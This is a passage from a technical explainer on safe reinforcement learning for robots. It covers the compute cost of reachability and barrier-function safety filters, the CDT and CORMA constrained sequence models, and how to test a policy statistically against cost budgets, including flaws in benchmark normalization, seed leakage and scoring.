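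Other factors add much less computation. According to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026), the work grows in proportion to the time horizon and with the square of the number of discrete modes, such as standing and walking. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at roughly five or six state variables. Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* that computing the grid in advance also requires engineers to know the system and its environment fully beforehand.

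For smaller systems, engineers can now recompute reachable sets while the robot is running. Previously, they spent minutes to hours on each set and then kept it fixed. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that handles up to four dimensions. On a workstation, it solved a standard three-dimensional pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds and a four-dimensional problem, on a grid with 31 points per dimension, in 16 milliseconds. On a small embedded computer, it solved the three-dimensional problem 66 times per second with 41 points per dimension.

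A filter of this kind can recompute its safe set whenever the wind or the obstacles change, but even on faster hardware, the computation grows exponentially with the number of grid dimensions. A six-dimensional grid with 31 points per dimension has 961 times as many points as the four-dimensional one. At the same speed per point, recomputing the safe set would take about 15 seconds, which is far too slow for correcting individual actions.

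### The delay of a safety filter

A barrier-function filter typically solves a small quadratic program at every step. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (2026) compares two ways of solving it, using the same states and proposed actions in a two-obstacle simulation. A standard solver took 0.66 milliseconds on average and 20 at worst. A direct formula, combined with a check that its answer is exact, took 0.017 milliseconds on average and 3.8 at worst. The worst case often matters more than the average, because a robot that needs a new command every 10 milliseconds can't wait 20.

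Direct formulas lose their advantage when there are many constraints, because the program must determine which ones restrict the action. With ten constraints, there are up to 1,024 combinations. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) recommends a formula for problems with many commands and few constraints, and a solver in the opposite case.

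Some machines leave very little time to compute each command. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) tests its filter on an electric motor drive that needs a new command every 0.15 milliseconds. The filter's slowest calculation took 0.028 milliseconds.

Predictive filters need more computation because they plan several steps ahead. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) kept the form of the quadratic program but learned its constraints by trial and error, and ran a fixed number of solver iterations at each step. On three simulated systems, the learned filter used between 21,000 and 60,000 arithmetic operations per step, compared with 1.0 to 2.6 million for the predictive filter. The time saved depends on the hardware.

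The learned filter is fast but must first be trained, and it violates constraints during training. Yin and colleagues also provide a test that can certify the trained filter, but the proof covers only linear systems, and the test needs a model of the system, which training does not. The certificate applies only if the solver runs until it converges, which may take more iterations than the fast version uses.

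Gould and colleagues' planner needs neither the grid nor the training. It samples many sequences of commands and, for each one, computes lower and upper bounds on every state variable that hold for any disturbance within a given range. This takes only about twice as much computation as simulating an ordinary trajectory, because the program tracks two numbers per variable instead of one, so the method remains practical for a six-dimensional vehicle model. In a racing simulation, the bounds reduced safety violations by more than 99%. However, the bounds can be too conservative, and the guarantee for each plan covers only its planning horizon.

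### How constraints lengthen a sequence model's input

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) needs no solver and no simulation at run time, but it processes a stretch of history before every action. Each step in this history has three tokens for the state, the action and the return-to-go, plus one cost-to-go token for each constraint. With a context of K steps and m constraints, the length of the sequence is

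$$n=K\,(3+m).$$

Attention compares every token with every other, so the computation grows with $n^2$, where $n$ is the sequence length. With a context of 20 steps, one constraint gives 80 tokens and 6,400 pairs, while four constraints give 140 tokens and 19,600 pairs. Going from one constraint to four therefore makes the sequence 75% longer but roughly triples the attention computation.

The total computation grows less than that. For a sequence of n tokens, each a list of d numbers, a standard transformer layer performs about $2n^2d$ multiplications for attention and $12nd^2$ for everything else. With d = 128, four constraints take 1.9 times as much computation as one. Attention makes up more than half of the total only when the sequence is longer than 6d = 768 tokens. Engineers could put all the remaining budgets into a single token, which would keep the sequence at 80 tokens for any number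 of constraints.

### CORMA: a return predictor for each budget

Ni and colleagues designed CORMA (October 2026) to reduce this computation and to handle budgets that conflict. An ambitious return target may suit a generous speed budget but not a tight collision budget. CORMA therefore sets the target in several steps before choosing an action:

1. For each constraint, a separate network receives the recent history with only that constraint's cost-to-go. It predicts a normal distribution of suitable returns-to-go, with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$.
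2. A small network called the router receives the current state and the fraction of each budget that remains. It assigns each prediction a weight $\alpha_i$, and the weights add up to 1.
3. The program raises each distribution to the power of its weight, multiplies them together, and draws a target return from the result.
4. The action network receives the history with this target and all the costs-to-go, and predicts the action.

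The combined distribution is also normal, with

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\sum_i\frac{\alpha_i}{\sigma_i^2},\qquad \mu=\sigma^2\sum_i\frac{\alpha_i\,\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Suppose the collision predictor gives a mean of 40 with a variance of 4, the speed predictor gives 60 with a variance of 16, and both have a weight of 1/2. The combined mean is 44, which is closer to the more certain prediction but still above the 40 that suits the collision budget. The combined mean always lies between the individual ones, so it favors the strictest budget only if the router gives that budget enough weight. The router is trained to match recorded returns, with no direct penalty for exceeding a budget.

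Training has three stages. The action network learns from all the recordings. Each return predictor then learns from the highest-return fifth of the episodes whose cost for its constraint is at or below the median. The router trains last, with everything else frozen. Ni and colleagues also tried training all the parts together on four tasks with three budgets. The highest ratio of cost to budget averaged 2.48 with joint training, compared with 0.94 for training in stages.

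Both the action network and the return predictors use Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that keeps a summary $h_t$ of fixed size and updates it with each new token $x_t$:

$$h_t=A_t\,h_{t-1}+B_t\,x_t .$$

The current token determines $A_t$ and $B_t$, and therefore how much of the old summary remains. Each token takes the same amount of computation, so the total grows in proportion to sequence length. Adding constraints still slows CORMA, because each one adds a token per step and another return predictor.

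All the tests had a budget for collisions (or leaving the permitted area) and one for high speed, and some had a third for low speed. In the table, a model meets its budgets only if each cost is within its own budget. The familiar combinations occur in the training data, and the new ones all have three budgets.

| Model | Delay per action | Training time | Familiar combinations met | Tasks met with new combinations |
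|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 8 ms | 15.8 hours | 5 of 30 | 0 of 9 |
| Mamba without return predictors | 3 ms | 11.6 hours | 12 of 30 | 2 of 9 |
| Transformer with return predictors | 10 ms | 17.9 hours | 14 of 30 | 3 of 9 |
| CORMA | 5 ms | 13.6 hours | 26 of 30 | 9 of 9 |

Ni and colleagues report the drop from 8 to 5 milliseconds as a 37% reduction. All of it comes from Mamba, since the return predictors and the router add about 2 milliseconds to either type of network. These delays can be compared with one another, but not with those of the safety filters above, which were measured on different tasks and hardware.

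Ni and colleagues used 50 steps of history in their later experiments, which may also favor Mamba. On three tasks, the transformer's cost was lowest with 30 steps, at 1.15 times the budget, and rose to 1.93 times with 50. Mamba's cost fell from 1.10 to 0.94 times the budget over the same increase. A transformer with 30 steps would also have only 36% as many pairs of tokens to compare as one with 50.

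The number of budgets also affects how CORMA compares with CAPS, which switches between a reward-maximizing and a cost-minimizing policy. With two budgets, both methods met all 15 familiar combinations, but CORMA's average return was higher, at 83 compared with 77. With three budgets, CORMA met 11 of 15 combinations and CAPS met 4.

In a harder test, Ni and colleagues removed every recorded episode that met all the budgets, so the models had to combine safe behavior from different episodes. CORMA met the budgets in all 12 tasks, the transformer with return predictors in 5 and CDT in 1.

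The results for new combinations are weak evidence of how the methods handle new budgets, because the budgets differed from familiar ones by an average of at most 5%. In the main comparison, CORMA's highest ratio of cost to budget averaged about 0.94 on the tasks with three budgets. If engineers cut every budget by 5% and the policy ignored the change, that average would rise only to about 0.98. CDT's failures are also weak evidence, since it had already failed 14 of the 15 familiar combinations with three budgets. Ni and colleagues tested changes of up to 15% on a single task, in which a drone flies in a circle, and CORMA also stayed within all three budgets there.

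Ni and colleagues prove a bound on how far CORMA's costs can differ from those of an ideal policy, but the bound grows with the square of the episode length. With three budgets and 100 steps, the bound reaches half of the largest possible cost even if each difference it sums is only 0.001.

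## Testing whether the finished policy is safe

Proofs about learned policies usually rest on idealized assumptions or give bounds too loose to settle whether a particular policy is safe. Engineers therefore have to test the policy they intend to deploy, in this order:

1. *Restate the requirement.* Write down the budget or the allowed probability, whether it applies to each episode or to the average, and whether it covers training.
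2. *Choose a measure that matches the requirement*, and fix the number of test episodes before seeing any results.
3. *Vary the budget*, if the policy has to work with more than one.
4. *Shift the environment*, changing one condition at a time.

### Choosing a measure

| Requirement | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Average cost within the budget | Mean cost per episode, with a confidence interval |
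| Every episode within the budget | Share of episodes over the budget |
| Limited harm in bad episodes | Mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes |
| No violations, or a bound on their probability | Share of episodes with any violation, with an upper confidence bound |
| Safety during learning | All violations in training, including those from training a filter |
| Safety that depends on a filter | How often the filter intervenes, how large its corrections are and how often it finds no safe action |

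A policy can keep its mean cost within the budget and still commit frequent violations. The delivery robot, for example, meets its budget of 0.5 but collides in one delivery out of eight. In general, a mean cost of 80% of the budget guarantees only that fewer than 80% of episodes exceed the budget.

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) object to positive budgets when a single violation would be catastrophic. They judge only the finished policy, not violations during training, which is reasonable if training takes place in a simulator.

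Since a filter can hide an unsafe policy, engineers should also run the policy without it in simulation.

### What the benchmarks count as safe

Most published results come from two benchmarks. Safety-Gymnasium provides simulated tasks for policies that learn by acting, usually with a cost budget of 25 per episode. This lets a navigating robot commit one kind of violation for 25 steps. The benchmark's paper, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), divides each cost by the budget and reports results from 10 evaluation runs over three random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, so each seed produces a different policy.

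DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) is the collection of recorded episodes that most of the offline methods above learn from. Of its 38 tasks, 21 use Safety-Gymnasium. In 16 of these, a simple robot or a car reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes a box or drives in circles. In the other five, a walking or swimming robot has to obey a speed limit. Eight more tasks come from Bullet-Safety-Gym, where a ball, car, drone or ant runs or circles. The last nine are driving tasks in the MetaDrive simulator, which combine three levels of road difficulty with three of traffic density.

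Researchers test the trained policies in the simulators. Liu and colleagues define the normalized cost as

$$C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon},$$

where $C$ is the measured cost, κ is the budget and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The budgets are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two simulators. For each budget, researchers run 20 episodes with each of three seeds. They call a method safe on a task if its normalized cost, averaged over everything, is below 1.

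A policy can pass this test even if its cost doesn't change with the budget. If its cost is always 15, its normalized costs for budgets of 10, 20 and 40 are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The average is 0.875, so the policy counts as safe, even though it exceeds the strictest budget by 50%. With these budgets, any constant cost below 17.1 passes.

Some tasks are also easy to pass. In Bai and colleagues' results, a policy that imitates all the recorded episodes, with no safety method, counts as safe on seven of 34 tasks. A new method's success on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that its safety mechanism works.

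### How many episodes a claim needs

If a policy violates the requirement in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the probability of $n$ independent episodes without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ for which this probability is 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Sixty episodes without a failure give an upper bound of 4.9% on the policy's failure rate. The policy may never fail, but the test can't rule out a failure rate of one episode in 21. The table shows how many episodes it takes to support stronger claims.

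| Claim, with 95% confidence | Episodes needed with no violation | Episodes needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |
| Below 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

Engineers have to choose the row and column before testing, because the confidence level no longer holds if they extend the test whenever a violation occurs. Good policies also often fail short tests. A policy with a true violation rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 episodes without a violation.

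Estimates of average cost are uncertain too. In a test of 20 deliveries, the delivery robot passes if it has at most two collisions. If it takes the fast route 25% of the time, it exactly meets its budget of 0.5 and passes 54% of the time. A robot with an average cost of twice the budget passes 9% of the time. A robot that takes the fast route 20% of the time has an average cost of 0.4, but it needs about 390 deliveries to have a 50% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its average cost is below 0.5.

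All these calculations require independent episodes drawn from the conditions in which the policy will be used. If the policy and simulator are both deterministic, running each of 20 scenarios ten times still gives only 20 independent tests.

### Why three policies don't make one large test

The usual 60 episodes per budget come from three separately trained policies, with 20 episodes each. An engineer will deploy only one of them, and 20 clean episodes give an upper bound of 13.9% on its violation rate. Pooling all 60 episodes can understate that rate. If two of the policies never fail and the third fails in 10% of episodes, all 60 episodes will be clean 12% of the time. The pooled upper bound would then be 4.9%, about half the third policy's actual failure rate.

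Averages can hide an unsafe policy in the same way. On one navigation task, Keswani and colleagues report a normalized cost of 0.65 for their method, FOCAL, with a standard deviation of 1.10 across three training runs, and count it as safe. Costs can't be negative, so one policy must have had an average cost of about 1.9 times the budget and the other two almost none.

The strength of the evidence about a training method, as opposed to one policy, depends on the number of training runs. If three runs all produce safe policies, the 95% upper bound on the share of unsafe runs is 63%. If ten runs all do, it is still 26%. Testing each policy for longer doesn't lower these bounds.

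Comparisons between methods have the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Agarwal and colleagues of learning from limited experience in Atari games. More than half of the time, comparing average scores from five runs per game indicated an improvement where none existed. Agarwal and colleagues recommend averaging only the middle half of the runs. That makes sense for returns, but a safety test should keep the worst runs, because they may include the policy that causes an accident.

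Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, treated each training run as one observation. They gave some driving policies a reward bonus that depended on a safety score from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption. As a control, they gave other policies a bonus based on a constant instead.

Of the test episodes, 28.1% were catastrophic for policies trained without a bonus, compared with 19.2% for those trained with the real score as a bonus and 17.6% for those trained with a constant bonus. The improvement therefore didn't require the score to detect hazards. Even the difference between no bonus and the constant was uncertain, because it came from only 25 policies, tested over 5,000 episodes, and was smaller than the experiment could reliably detect.

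### Varying the budget and the environment

*SGPC* (2026) tests its online learning method with Safety-Gymnasium's usual budget of 25 and with budgets of 15 and 5. If a policy takes the budget as an input, engineers should also test it with budgets between and outside those used in training. They should report the results for each budget separately and check whether cost and return change with the budget. A policy whose cost stays at 4 is within budgets of 5, 15 and 25, but it isn't using the extra allowance.

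Tests can usefully vary the environment's layout (as SCARED's tests did), the lighting, the floor's friction, the robot's load and the behavior of people nearby. Camera position also matters if safety depends on images. When Tetteh and Fleming rendered the same racing episodes from four viewpoints, the CLIP score clearly fell before collisions only in the driver's view. Moving the camera could therefore remove a warning signal even if the car and track stayed the same.

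Engineers should also check that the test scenarios were not used in training. MetaDrive selects a scenario by dividing a seed by the number of scenarios, 100 by default, and taking the remainder. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports that test seeds 10,000 to 10,019 therefore mapped to scenarios 0 to 19, which were in the training set. Its remedy was to raise the number of scenarios to 10,000, but the same formula still gives remainders of 0 to 19.

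Tetteh and Fleming's *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) later found that every test seed in its own set-up also led to a training scenario, so it described its MetaDrive results as performance on familiar roads. MetaDrive can also change the traffic at every reset, so two policies may face different traffic in the same scenario. Fixing the traffic makes their comparison fairer, but estimating accident risk requires varied traffic.

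### Why published comparisons are uneven

Papers often judge the same method with different budgets. For FISOR, the earlier method with a hazard critic, Keswani and colleagues report a cost of 0.55 times the budget on the running-drone task, Bai and colleagues report 0.16, and Su and colleagues report 2.52. The first two figures probably describe the same behavior. Keswani and colleagues used a budget of 5, so their figure corresponds to a cost of 2.75. Bai and colleagues used budgets of 10, 20 and 40, and dividing 2.75 by each budget and averaging the results gives 0.16. Su and colleagues used the same three budgets, but their figure implies a cost of about 43 if the policy behaved the same way for each budget.

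Even in Bai and colleagues' comparison, CDT and RCDT each had to use one policy for all three budgets, while methods such as BCQ-Lagrangian trained a separate policy for each budget.

Repeating an experiment can change whether a policy stays within the same cost budget. Bai and colleagues retrained CDT with its developers' code and recommended settings. Their verdict differs from the one in Su and colleagues' table on six of the 34 tasks that both papers cover. On two box-pushing tasks, CDT's cost was 1.11 and 1.69 times the budget in the new runs, compared with 0.48 and 0.65 in the older results. On the other four, CDT went from over the budget to within it. These differences make narrow passes unconvincing, and nine of RCDT's 29 passes have costs between 0.95 and 0.99 times the budget.

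Tuning effort is harder to see. Researchers usually tune their own method to the test tasks, but may run the alternatives with default settings or copy results from earlier papers, as Bai and colleagues did for some methods. Filters often have better information than the methods they are compared with, as the 2025 probabilistic shield and Oh and colleagues' rollout-based filter did in comparisons with constrained training.

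Scoring software can also be wrong. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026), an audit of a safety leaderboard for vision-language-action models, found a penalty that applied only when the robot succeeded. It also cites an earlier audit in which repairing the success checks of seven robot benchmarks reversed rankings. In nine of Tetteh and Fleming's training runs, the CLIP bonus made up more than 99% of the logged return, which therefore barely measured driving performance. If engineers keep complete recordings of test episodes, they can rescore them after correcting such an error.

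Most of these comparisons take place only in simulation. If a delivery takes ten minutes, one robot would have to drive continuously for 208 days to complete 30,000 deliveries, so evidence about very rare accidents has to come largely from simulators. But running more simulated episodes can't correct a wrong simulator. If the simulator halves the fast route's collision probability, as the log of eight fast trips did, a robot that collides in 5% of simulated deliveries will collide in 10% of real ones. At that rate, twenty deliveries on the real floor have an 88% chance of including at least one collision. Twenty deliveries can't show that the robot is safe, but a cluster of collisions among them would reveal that the simulator underestimates the risk.
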